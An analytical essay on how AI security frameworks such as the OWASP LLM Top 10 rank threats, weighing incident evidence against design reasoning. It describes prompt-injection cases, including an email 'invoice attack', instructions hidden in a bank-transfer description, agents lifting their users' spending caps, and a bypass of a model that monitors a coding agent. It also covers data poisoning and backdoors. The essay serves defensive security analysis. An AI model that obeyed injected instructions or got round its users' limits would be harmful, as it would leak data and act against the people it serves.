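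Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed companies for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Data poisoning was prominent among the attacks that interviewees feared, and most of the organizations lacked the means to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. Either side could cite these interviews, which show that companies need guidance but not that anyone has poisoned their data.

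The title of a 2022 paper by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, "*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*", makes a good slogan for the evidence-driven side. A gradient shows how each small change to an input would change the model's output, and many published attacks use it to find the most damaging change. The paper combines a review of research with cases from industry, including phishing pages that got past a detector based on machine learning. The attackers had guessed at simple changes to the pages' appearance, which worked well enough that they didn't need gradients.

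In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues used a survey of people who build and run machine-learning systems to compare those systems with the assumptions in research. Every type of attack they considered could apply to some system in use, but researchers often gave the attacker more access to data and models than an outsider would have. This supports listing the attacks but also gives reason to doubt how they are ranked. Practitioner surveys are a limited record of attacks, because a company that never looks for them will have none to report.

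The slogan began as a criticism of AI-specific attacks, but now that language models are in use, it no longer counts against all of them. The invoice attack requires only an email address and a sentence of English, with no gradient or access to the model. If real attackers prefer methods that take little effort, frameworks should rank gradient-based attacks low and take prompt injection seriously.

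### Setting the research against the incidents

A more recent group of studies compares the concerns of researchers and companies with the contents of incident databases. The broadest, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), examined the policies under which 264 AI vendors accept reports of security flaws. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks. The researchers also took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, and kept about 320 that involved vendors in their sample. They then sorted papers published at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 by topic.

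Vendors' attention matched the incidents fairly well on privacy, which accounted for 11% of incidents. Every vendor that mentioned data access accepted reports about it. The match was poor for model theft and adversarial examples, which got a lot of attention from several large vendors but each made up less than 10% of incidents. Together with poisoning, they took up more than half of the conference papers. The gap was widest for content. Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about them.

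The comparison does not justify putting toxic output first in security frameworks. A chatbot that invents a fact has caused an incident without anyone attacking it, and a vendor can't fix that the way it would fix a leaking database. An editor ranking attacks by frequency has to remove such cases first, which leaves far fewer incidents. Piao and colleagues also point out that misinformation is easy to notice and attracts news coverage, whereas a vendor may quietly fix the flaw behind a technical attack or never detect the attack. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what the news covers than of what attackers do.

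Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, used the same database for a later period. He sorted 133 incidents reported between 30 May and 17 November 2025 into nine categories of his own. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain problems for seven. The other six categories, which include poisoning, privacy and adversarial attacks, accounted for the remaining nine.

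The top category is too broad to show much about how common any one kind of attack is. Huwyler's "misuse" counts prompt injection together with deepfakes, disinformation and employees using AI tools without permission. The paper is also inconsistent, because its methods section dates the 133 incidents from 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases, rather than misuse, as the most common. Both versions rank adversarial attacks well below their prominence in the research literature, which agrees with Piao and colleagues.

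Other researchers compare sources to find threats to add to the list. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. They report several that ATLAS does not cover, including theft of models through commercial interfaces and leakage of training data that a model has memorized. They treat a threat's absence from ATLAS as a gap to fill. Someone who ranks threats by observed exploitation would first ask whether any attacker had used it, and we can't tell that from a list drawn mostly from papers. The 26 ATLAS cases don't necessarily show this either. Foundjem and colleagues call them real-world incidents, but ATLAS also publishes red-team exercises as case studies.

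Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, gathered 1,214 records of techniques used by 44 threat groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare. They complain that researchers have built threat models for medical AI mainly from laboratory demonstrations, and argue that the attackers in their records could reach a hospital's AI systems with techniques they already use. The argument is sensible, but it depends on matching ATT&CK entries to ATLAS entries. MITRE publishes only 33 of these links, and Rahi and colleagues inferred the rest. The routes they identified from known attackers to medical AI are still forecasts.

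### What exploitation records leave out

EPSS can score only vulnerabilities with a CVE number, and its sensors mostly detect attacks for which someone has written a signature. The invoice attack is hard to assign a CVE number because it exploits a design that many products share, and it is hard to write a signature for because an attacker can reword the hidden sentence every time. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors sit mainly at the public edge of networks and are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. Attacks on an assistant that reads mail inside a company would be hard for them to detect too.

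Defenders of exploitation data can reply that records of individual bugs together provide evidence about design. CISA made this case in a review published in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue belong to types of weakness that have been in MITRE's annual top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA advises software producers to eliminate whole classes of weakness during development, because this also removes bugs that nobody has found. McGraw drew much the same lesson from "penetrate and patch".

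This reply works well for SQL injection, which has a long record of separate bugs, but less well for a weakness with only a few recorded attacks. When MITRE ranked types of weakness using recently published vulnerabilities from CISA's catalogue, it had 182 records, compared with about 39,000 for its usual list. Below tenth place, a single record could change the order. An editor who ranked AI attacks by confirmed incidents would have even less data, and one well-publicized case might move an entry several places.

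EPSS also forecasts over a shorter period than design decisions require. Its first version predicted attacks over the year after a vulnerability's publication. Users found this impractical because they were deciding what to repair in the next round of updates, so the second version switched to 30 days. Scores change daily, and a team that guesses wrong this month can correct itself next month. A developer deciding whether a mail assistant may write to outsiders needs a forecast for the years in which people will use it. The success of EPSS is strong evidence about how to order repairs but much weaker evidence about how to order design decisions.

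A new technology also has little history on which to base the longer forecast. Supporters of the evidence-driven approach answer that attackers have repeatedly chosen easy methods and exposed targets, so an editor can ask which new attacks share those features. Prompt injection fits this pattern well, while stealing a model through thousands of careful queries fits it less well. But the editor is then reasoning from a design to a likely attack, much as McGraw would, with attackers' habits as an extra constraint.

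Some attacks leave few traces even after years of use. In the healthcare data, the share of techniques for gaining initial access fell from 9% in 2017 to zero in 2024, although intruders must still have got in. Rahi and colleagues suggest that attackers generated fewer reports because they moved to methods that leave less evidence, such as logging in with real accounts. No technique for scouting a target reached either of their top two priority levels, but they advise defenders to keep watching for scouting because the records cannot be used to rank techniques at that stage of an attack.

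A ranking by observed exploitation does not strictly need victims, despite complaints that it does, because CISA also counts failed attempts. Most victims are also not the first. CISA's review found that most compromises in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years came from opportunistic criminals scanning the internet for known, exposed vulnerabilities. A defender who promptly addresses attacks already seen elsewhere will avoid most of that harm. The first few organizations are still harmed before others have evidence to act on, and a new attack that spreads in a day leaves little time to learn from them.

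CISA can also be late to add a flaw to its catalogue. The security company runZero found that ready-made attack tools often appear days, weeks or even years before the listing. Tod Beardsley, who wrote runZero's analysis, *KEVology*, and used to run the catalogue at CISA, warns that people treat the catalogue as a checklist of repairs, which was never its purpose. CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* page likewise advises organizations to use it as one input when they set priorities.

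CISA has now written this into its orders to federal agencies. CISA says Binding Operational Directive 26-04 directs them to set repair priorities by whether the flaw is in the catalogue, how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. The directive covers ordinary vulnerabilities, but the same criteria also suit the invoice attack. Anyone can email the employee, a criminal could send the same message to thousands of companies, and the assistant can open every file she can. A security chief could establish those three facts before the first theft, and would need an incident record only to establish known exploitation.

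## Whether speculative threats crowd out ordinary security flaws

Suppose the security chief spends a month guarding the mail assistant against hidden instructions, and during that month a thief copies the customer files from the storage server, which had no password. A critic of early listing might blame the editors who ranked prompt injection first. The critic would be claiming both that the editors exaggerated an AI-specific attack and that this distracted the security chief from a conventional flaw. The first claim can be true without the second, because the security chief could believe an exaggerated warning and still set a password on the server.

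The Cato Institute, a think tank with a project to counter threat inflation, argues that in US national security, exaggerating sensational but improbable threats leaves people less prepared for much likelier ones. That sounds reasonable for anyone with limited time, but there still needs to be evidence that it happened.

### Where the idea of threat inflation comes from

The term "threat inflation" came into popular use after the US government argued for invading Iraq with claims about weapons that turned out to be wrong. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". They use this definition as a baseline and acknowledge that several contributors to their book find it imperfect. One difficulty is that it seems to require an intention to exaggerate. Another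 is that nobody has the disinterested analysis available during the argument.

Scholars explain threat inflation in four ways, only one of which centers on self-interest. Realists point out that leaders plan for the worst because they can't know what an adversary intends, so a warning that looks inflated afterwards may have been reasonable at the time. Psychologists look at mental shortcuts, such as fitting new facts to an existing belief. A third group studies who gains money, votes or influence from a threat. Constructivists study how a society's identity and norms shape what it fears.

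An OWASP volunteer who overrates prompt injection could be honestly planning for the worst or hoping to sell a product, and readers usually can't tell which. Comparing the published claim with the evidence is more useful than guessing at the motive. By this standard, an editor inflates a threat by presenting it as more likely, more serious or newer than the evidence supports.

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, applied the idea to cybersecurity, complaining that US officials were predicting catastrophe without evidence that the public could check. An influential commission had warned, for example, that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared probing to trying doorknobs, since an unskilled intruder can do it and it doesn't show that anyone got in. The television program *60 Minutes* had blamed hackers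 for blackouts in Brazil, relying on unnamed intelligence sources, but the claim was false.

Brito and Watkins also object to putting different threats under one name. Before the Iraq war, officials talked about "weapons of mass destruction", which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear weapon would have been far more destructive, but Iraq was more likely to have the other two. The shared name let officials combine the likelihood of chemical or biological weapons with the destructiveness of nuclear ones. Brito and Watkins saw the same thing in cybersecurity, where people cited cases of espionage as evidence that someone might bring down the power grid.

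*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you probably live in a bad neighborhood. It also objects to the demand for numbers, since nobody insists on an accurate count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. That is a fair answer to someone who wants a threat left off a list altogether, but it is less useful for ranking threats, because we can know that spies are a problem without knowing whether they are a bigger problem than the other threats on the list.

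### Three checks on two entries

Brito and Watkins's argument suggests checking likelihood and severity separately, using evidence about the same kind of event for both. Editors of AI threat lists also need to check whether each flaw is new. If they present an old flaw as a new one, a company may buy a new product when a control it already owns would work.

Prompt injection rates reasonably high on likelihood because it is easy to try and researchers have repeatedly made it work. But it would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), so its first place depends on expert judgment.

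The severity of prompt injection varies enormously with the product. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to say something rude has carried out a prompt injection, and so has an outsider who gets a mail assistant to forward private files. An editor who counts the rude chatbots to show that the attack is common, then cites the stolen files to show that it is grave, repeats the mistake about weapons of mass destruction. The method of attack is new, because there is no equivalent of the parameterized query to prevent it. But the damage is an ordinary data leak, and the most dependable remedy is the old practice of limiting what the program can do.

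Data and model poisoning was fourth on OWASP's list in 2025 and is now fifth. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with the data used for initial training, fine-tuning, and embeddings, which are numerical representations of documents that a system can store for lookup. Attackers can reach some of this data more easily than the rest. Klaus Haller, a security architect, thinks the risk applies to public training data but much less to a company's internal data. His *Securing AI* (2024) compares tampering with internal data to the fraud and sabotage that databases faced before AI.

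OWASP's references for the entry include MITRE's case study of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Most of the others are research or explanatory articles. One reports on models containing hidden malicious code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But that is ordinary malware in a model file, which OWASP itself describes as a risk beyond data poisoning.

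OWASP warns that an attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger, and that this might allow someone to bypass a login or run hidden commands. That could happen only if the developer has let the model decide who can log in or what to run. A poisoned model that only drafts advertisements can do neither. The entry also includes unverified training data and users who paste in confidential material. These are probably much more common than deliberate backdoors, but they don't require an attacker, so they are poor evidence that attackers are poisoning models.

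Both entries describe real weaknesses. Any exaggeration comes from their breadth, because a reader can easily assume that the most common case is also the worst.

### Who gains from a long list of threats

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced the new language-model list together with four new sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, all of which sell security products or services. Palo Alto Networks, also a security company, says in the announcement that it contributes to the list. OWASP also promoted an expanded directory of AI security products. Wilson, the list's founder, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam. Other vendors can use the finished list in their marketing. Meiri's (2026) summary of the new edition for Akamai, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, includes Akamai's own AI firewall among the key takeaways.

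Interests like these can badly distort an estimate. Brito and Watkins recall the supposed missile gap of around 1960, when the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had between 500 and 1,000 long-range missiles and the CIA estimated 50. A large Soviet lead would have strengthened the Air Force's case for taking money from the Army and Navy.

But an author with a financial interest in a threat can still be right about it. Princeton CITP's reply accepts that defense contractors flocked to cybersecurity for the money, but points out that researchers and practitioners had been discussing the same problems long before. Similarly, Wilson based his first draft in 2023 on published research, and prompt injection was already ranked first before the 2026 sponsors joined, so their sponsorship can't explain its ranking.

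The missile gap also suggests checking for bias by getting a second estimate from people who don't gain from the answer. OWASP could publish its votes by type of employer. It would be suspicious if sellers of prompt filters ranked prompt injection far higher than buyers did, or if the recommended remedies favored products over free changes to settings. The 2026 edition does fairly well on the second test. Its main advice is to limit the damage a manipulated model can do, and a developer can often follow it just by removing permissions. OWASP also published incident figures that fit poorly with its own first entry, which a group trying to sell that threat would probably have avoided.

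Researchers have a different incentive, which is to publish. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected 16 reviews of AI security and found that they cite 644 different papers about attacks and 518 about defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to one. The ratio was 2.10 to one at security conferences and journals and 1.12 to one at AI venues. NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, had more defense papers than attack papers.

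The overall ratio of attack papers to defense papers is not a reliable measure of the whole field, because it depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting duplicates, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. Removing one review of a single class of attack, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Removing instead a review of a single class of defense, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers, raises it to 1.92.

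Zhang's account of how researchers judge attack and defense papers matters more for lists of threats. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Gradient inversion, for example, reconstructs private training data from the updates a model sends out during training. It works best when each update comes from a single training example, which is unusually easy for the attacker. An editor who reads only the headline result could overestimate how likely and how severe the attack is.

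Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers, and notes that some of them show that a threat had been exaggerated. The count may understate defense work, because companies have little reason to publish theirs. Attack papers might also outnumber defense papers even if the attacks are realistic, since the field may be better at finding problems than at solving them.

### A missing lock

Rich Harang, a security researcher at Nvidia who contributed to the first edition of OWASP's list but not the second, broadly approves of the list and offers the most useful criticism of it. Harang (2025), in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, calls prompt injection the most important entry to get right and says OWASP's volunteers basically did, though he would have put more emphasis on indirect prompt injection. He also praises the advice to find out which programs use a model's output and to make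 that output safe for them.

He also likes the remedies under Excessive Agency, though he would rename the entry "Failure to Implement Least Privilege". Least privilege is the long-established principle of giving a program only the access it needs. Much of what he likes in the list is therefore ordinary security engineering applied to a new kind of program.

Harang's main complaint is that OWASP's entry on poisoning doesn't mention access control for the training data. He considers it the most important protection because it lets only authorized people change the data. Cleaning the data doesn't help much if someone can contaminate it again. OWASP's volunteers did recommend keeping a record of each version of the data, which he thinks is important but much less so.

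The entry supports him. Its ten remedies include tracking where data came from, vetting suppliers and watching for unusual behavior during training, but none restricts who can change the data, even though the entry lists a lack of access restrictions among the causes of the problem. The closest remedy is to use infrastructure controls, but these only stop the model from reaching unintended data sources. OWASP's *Development-time threats* does tell developers to protect the integrity of training data to prevent poisoning, but it is part of a separate guide, so a developer who read only the top ten would have missed this advice.

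Harang also found that the list included sophisticated techniques that didn't address the problems they were meant to solve. For example, it included homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, as a way to prevent the disclosure of sensitive data. This can hide a user's questions from an untrustworthy company that runs the model, but it doesn't stop the model from revealing someone else's data to a user who asks for it.

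This is the clearest example of speculative threats displacing an ordinary control, and it happened inside the list itself. But it comes from only one edition, and it shows what the volunteers wrote, not what any company did as a result. A company might well have already restricted access to its training data. Harang himself says "that this exists is a net good", and asks for clearer remedies rather than different threats.

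### Is prompt injection overrated?

Some security engineers argue that most serious prompt injections are conventional flaws. A language model by itself can only produce text, and other software has to turn that text into an action. Suppose a car dealer's AI sales agent has a tool that sells a car at whatever price the model enters, and a customer persuades the agent to enter one dollar. These engineers would ask why the sales system accepted a price from the model instead of looking it up. A customer who discovered the tool's web address might have been able to send the one-dollar order directly.

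They treat stolen records the same way. If an agent can fetch another customer's file, somebody gave it access to every file when it needed only the current customer's. On this view, the company should limit the agent's access rather than work on making the model harder to fool.

The argument is convincing when the attacker is also the user, because the system can check what that user is allowed to do. It works less well for the invoice attack. The employee is allowed to read her own files and send email, and the assistant has her permissions, so every check passes. The dealer's system can look up the correct price of a car, but there is no similar record of who the employee might want to send a file to. Engineers who think prompt injection is overrated often make an exception for agents that have wide powers and act without the user seeing, as the mail assistant does.

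At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Harang and his Nvidia colleague Rebecca Lynch started from a similar premise but reached a different conclusion. According to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025), they told developers to design systems on the assumption that prompt injection will happen. They said an attacker can use anything the model can see, and that developers should distrust everything the model produces from an attacker's text. They also recommended the traditional measures of cleaning inputs and restricting access.

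A demonstration by Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity at the same conference supports both sides. He used Microsoft's software to build a customer-service agent modeled on one at the consulting firm McKinsey. When he emailed it instructions, it replied with customer records without anyone's approval. Microsoft blocked his particular prompts, but Zenity's Michael Bargury said that an attacker could reword them. The agent's permissions were too broad, which is a conventional mistake, but a developer who didn't know that an email could give the agent orders would have had less reason to notice it.

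The two sides therefore want companies to do much of the same work, and disagree mainly about what to call the problem. Critics who call prompt injection "overrated" have a fair point about companies that spend their budget on filters and leave permissions unchanged. But that is a weak reason to remove prompt injection from a list, because the name helps developers understand why permissions matter.

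### What has let intruders in

Haller argues more broadly for fixing ordinary flaws in servers and software tools before studying attacks on models. His reason is that criminals want to make money, and few of the attacks on the model itself in OWASP's first list promised quick money. A criminal who gets into an AI company's servers, however, can use them to mine cryptocurrency, and one who finds an open data store can demand a ransom.

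There is good evidence that attackers have used ordinary security flaws. Ray, open-source software for spreading AI computing over many machines, let anyone who could reach an unprotected installation give it tasks without logging in. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting this for months, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Ray's developer had disputed that this was a vulnerability, because it expected users to run the software inside a protected network.

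CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue also includes flaws in AI software. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows. An outsider could run commands on the server without logging in by misusing a function that checked user-submitted code. A developer could make the same mistake in a program unrelated to AI.

Not every well-known case is an attack, though. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to the internet. It held more than a million log entries, which included secret keys and users' chats. Haller cites other Wiz research, in which the firm found ways to reach other customers' resources on AI services from SAP, Hugging Face and Replicate. He also mentions Probllama, a flaw in the program Ollama, which runs language models, but he doesn't describe anyone exploiting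 the flaw maliciously.

| AI product | Conventional flaw | Made public | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Accepts tasks without a login | Attacks reported March 2024 | Observed exploitation |
| Langflow | Runs submitted code without a login | Added to CISA's catalogue May 2025 | Observed exploitation |
| DeepSeek's database | Open to the internet without a password | January 2025 | Exposure found by researchers |
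| Ollama | Checks its input poorly, so an attacker can overwrite files | 2024 | Demonstration by researchers |

If prompt injection is dismissed because researchers rather than criminals have demonstrated it, the last two rows deserve the same caution. The first two rows are stronger evidence. They show that attackers can profit from an AI product without fooling a model, but they don't show that conventional attacks outnumber AI-specific ones. CISA's conditions for listing a flaw fit a missing login much better than a prompt injection, so its catalogue would contain mostly conventional flaws even if the two kinds of attack were equally common.

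Microsoft's testers looked for both new and existing security risks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Blake Bullwinkel, Amanda Minnich and colleagues, draws eight lessons from attacking Microsoft's AI models and products. One is that language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. An example of an existing risk is a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could submit a specially made file that caused the service to send requests into the company's internal network. This attack, called server-side request forgery, exploits the outdated component rather than the model.

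Another lesson from Bullwinkel and colleagues agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues' slogan about gradients. Attackers may not need them, since simple prompts or a weakness elsewhere in the product may be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe prompt injections that work, so their experience doesn't support dropping the AI-specific entries. It also doesn't settle how to rank those entries, because they don't report what share of their successful attacks used each kind of flaw.

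### Other frameworks for ordinary flaws

A defender of AI-specific lists can reply that OWASP's list for web applications and CISA's catalogue already cover ordinary flaws such as missing passwords. A top ten for language models would be much less useful if half of it repeated them. Haller partly agrees, saying that security chiefs understand the ordinary risks and typically have the controls in place for their older applications.

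OWASP's wider guidance takes the same approach. Its *General controls* tells organizations to have a security program that covers the whole life of their AI systems. The September 2026 announcement also included a crosswalk, a document that matches OWASP's AI guidance to established security and compliance frameworks.

The reply works for the security chief, who has read the other lists, but less well for a developer who is building her first AI product and opens only the list with AI in its title. Wendy Nather of 1Password said at a panel alongside Black Hat that AI was bringing in new people who repeated mistakes others had made years ago. Haller, too, worries about AI systems that teams set up separately, without the firewalls and access controls that protect the rest of the company.

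Frameworks can address ordinary security flaws without adding entries. An AI-specific entry can name the conventional control that matters most for it, which is all Harang wanted from the entry on poisoning. Editors could leave open databases and outdated video tools to other frameworks, as long as they tell newcomers at the start to read those frameworks first.

### Whether teams have neglected the basics

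There seems to be no direct evidence that AI security lists have led teams to move effort away from ordinary flaws. Such evidence would have to come from the teams. A researcher could, for example, compare how quickly similar companies fixed ordinary flaws before and after some of them adopted an AI list. Budgets or work logs might also show whether time spent testing prompts replaced time spent on repairs or was added to it.

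Conventional flaws in AI products have likely causes other than attention to speculative threats, so they don't show that such threats crowd out ordinary security work. Nathan Hamiel and Nils Amiet of Kudelski Security told the Black Hat audience that old vulnerabilities were returning in AI coding tools. They had found two in a tool that their own company's developers used, and had stolen secret keys from CodeRabbit, a code-review service that has since fixed the problem. Amiet blamed developers' lack of security knowledge. Hamiel blamed the habit of giving AI access to everything because people expect it to do anything. Neither man blamed too much time spent on prompt injection, and studying OWASP's entry on Excessive Agency might have helped developers avoid the problem Hamiel described.

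Listing a threat early could even help a team fix ordinary flaws, depending on how the team responds. If the security chief buys a filter that looks for suspicious wording in emails, the storage server stays open. If she instead limits which files the assistant can reach, she first has to find out where the private files are kept and who else can open them, and she is likely to find the open server along the way.

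## Whether attackers will come once AI systems are worth attacking

Prompt injection was named in 2022, and researchers have since shown that it works against many products. Yet the huge theft that many of them expected had not happened by the summer of 2026. One explanation is that criminals are waiting until AI systems are worth attacking. If that is right, editors who rank threats by incidents will rank prompt injection low until shortly before it does serious damage.

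Alex Komoroske, a former manager at Google and Stripe, thought the only reason there had been no massive attack was "how early the adoption is, not because it's secured", according to the transcript of *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, a December 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, read the remark to Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in which people try to trick AI systems, and Schulhoff said he completely agreed.

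Later in the interview, Schulhoff offered a different reason, that agents are still too dumb to do much harm even when someone tricks them. He had often heard this used to explain why AI companies don't spend more on security. The show's own summary, Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, gives weak agents as the only reason. Low adoption and weak agents can't each be the only reason, and one may change without the other. If a company bought ten thousand assistants that only summarize mail, adoption would rise, but attackers would have no new way to get the mail out.

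### What an attacker compares

Komoroske's claim is easier to test when stated as a condition for choosing an attack. A criminal with limited time will pick an attack when its chance of success times its gain, minus its cost, exceeds what the best alternative would earn.

| Attack | Chance of success | Gain if it works | Cost | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft | 10% | $10,000 | $200 | $800 |
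| Prompt injection, agent with little access | 20% | $5,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Prompt injection, agent that can move $50,000 | 20% | $50,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| The same agent, once its model is ten times harder to fool | 2% | $50,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |

Although the prompt injection initially works twice as often as the password theft, the criminal prefers to steal passwords until the agent can move $14,000. The injection breaks even at $10,000, but password theft still earns more at that point. If password theft then improved to work 30% of the time, it would earn $2,800, and the criminal would switch to prompt injection only if the agent could move more than $24,000.

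The table treats each attack as a one-off, so it leaves out the main way that adoption matters. Suppose the $2,000 pays for finding a message that fools one popular assistant, and the criminal can send the same message to every company that uses that assistant. Each company yields $1,000 on average. If the criminal can spread the $2,000 over more than ten companies, prompt injection is more profitable than password theft, even though each agent still controls only $5,000.

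Some attackers don't want money. A spy might value one minister's mailbox at far more than $50,000, and a prankster may enjoy the work. These attackers also compare methods, but outsiders can't quantify how they choose.

### What deployment changes

Attackers stand to gain more as people give agents access to more of their accounts and data. According to a 2026 Menlo report quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36% of consumers have given agents access to their email, 29% to their cloud storage and 20% to their financial accounts. The invoice attack needs access only to email, so it already has more possible targets than an attack that moves money directly.

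To steal data, an attacker needs more than access. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private information, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. The mail assistant has all three abilities. In an interview published as Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026), he said the ability to send data out is normally the easiest of the three to remove. Removing it leaves the attacker with almost nothing to gain, however often the model is fooled.

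A spending cap should also limit an attacker's gain, but only if the agent can't change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted the caps.

Delivering an attack can cost very little. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe how testers from the security company Blue41 hid instructions in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the instructions and produced a convincing phishing message. But besides paying for the transfer, the testers had to write instructions that worked, and the customer would still have had to believe the message.

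Getting past a defended agent takes more work. TechRadar reports that researchers at Salt Labs tried several disguises on the agent Manus before an obscure way of writing JavaScript got their code to run. The flaw was then patched, so a criminal who had paid for the same research would have had to earn the money back before the patch. Ready-made tools could spread the expense over many criminals, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing them.

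The chance that an attack will succeed is the hardest quantity to estimate. Schulhoff described a study with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in which human attackers broke every defense in roughly 10 to 30 attempts. Half a year later, Willison wrote about a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, and all 6,000 attempts failed.

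If those emails were a fair sample of what criminals would send, the success rate is probably below one in 2,000. An attack on an agent that controls $50,000 would then bring in less than $25 per email on average. At that rate, prompt injection would pay only in bulk, like spam, and a large volume of email is easy to notice. The challenge brought in so much email that Google suspended an account. But the sample probably wasn't fair, since a criminal after real money would have more reason to persist than someone playing a game. Willison also warned that a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

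The evidence from August 2026 is also mixed. Anthropic published an outside test it had commissioned of its coding agent's auto mode, in which a separate model checks what the agent is about to do. None of 720 prompt injections succeeded against the three Anthropic models tested. Later that month, Rehberger reported a trick that, by his own count, got past auto mode 80% of the time. Willison agreed with a reader that this wasn't strictly a prompt injection, but that distinction would hardly matter to an attacker.

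Komoroske still seems right that these systems aren't secure. His use of "only" is harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in December 2025, because better-trained models may now be preventing some attacks. More capable agents could offset this effect, since an agent that is better at its job will also be better at the attacker's job once it has been fooled.

The alternatives to attacking AI systems are improving too. The security firm SOCRadar found more than 737,000 stolen payment card numbers on an unprotected server, according to TVN24's *Wykradli setki tysięcy numerów kart. Wystarczyło jedno polecenie*. The thieves gave an AI hacking tool a single instruction, and it searched for weaknesses in the victims' systems on its own. They used a second tool to break into eight institutions. They spent about $230 on the AI infrastructure, not counting their own time.

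Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* describes a similar campaign to collect passwords, though nobody has independently verified it across all the banks. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* reports a wave of such intrusions. The criminals in the card theft used AI as a tool and didn't have to fool anyone else's AI. Prompt injection could become more profitable every year and still not be an attacker's best choice while ordinary intrusion is this cheap.

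### What happened after older warnings

SQL injection fits Komoroske's argument well. Jeff Forristal described it in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998, and by his account Microsoft did not consider it a problem. Few websites then held much worth stealing. By September 2004, when an intruder used SQL injection against the payment processor CardSystems, an attacker could reach tens of millions of card numbers through a web form. US prosecutors later charged Albert Gonzalez with using SQL injection in thefts of more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems and other companies.

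The gap of almost six years is only a rough guide to how long attackers waited, because they had probably used the method earlier in break-ins that nobody recorded in detail. Attackers also got tools that found vulnerable pages automatically, so attacks were getting easier at the same time as they were becoming more rewarding. The threat has lasted even though programmers have a reliable fix. In May 2023, the criminal group Cl0p used a new SQL injection flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from thousands of organizations.

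Spectre is a much worse fit. Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory, and a hostile program can use these to work out data it isn't allowed to read. Researchers announced the weakness in January 2018, and it affected nearly every modern processor. In 2021 someone found working attack code on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, but it appeared to come from a commercial kit for security testers. There still seems to be no public record of a criminal using Spectre against a victim.

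Low adoption can't explain this, because vulnerable processors were already in wide use when Spectre was announced. The payoff condition explains it better, because Spectre is difficult to use and usually leaks data slowly, and a criminal who can already run a program on someone's computer has easier ways to steal from it. Processor and software makers also moved quickly to limit the weakness, so we can't know what attackers would have done without the warning.

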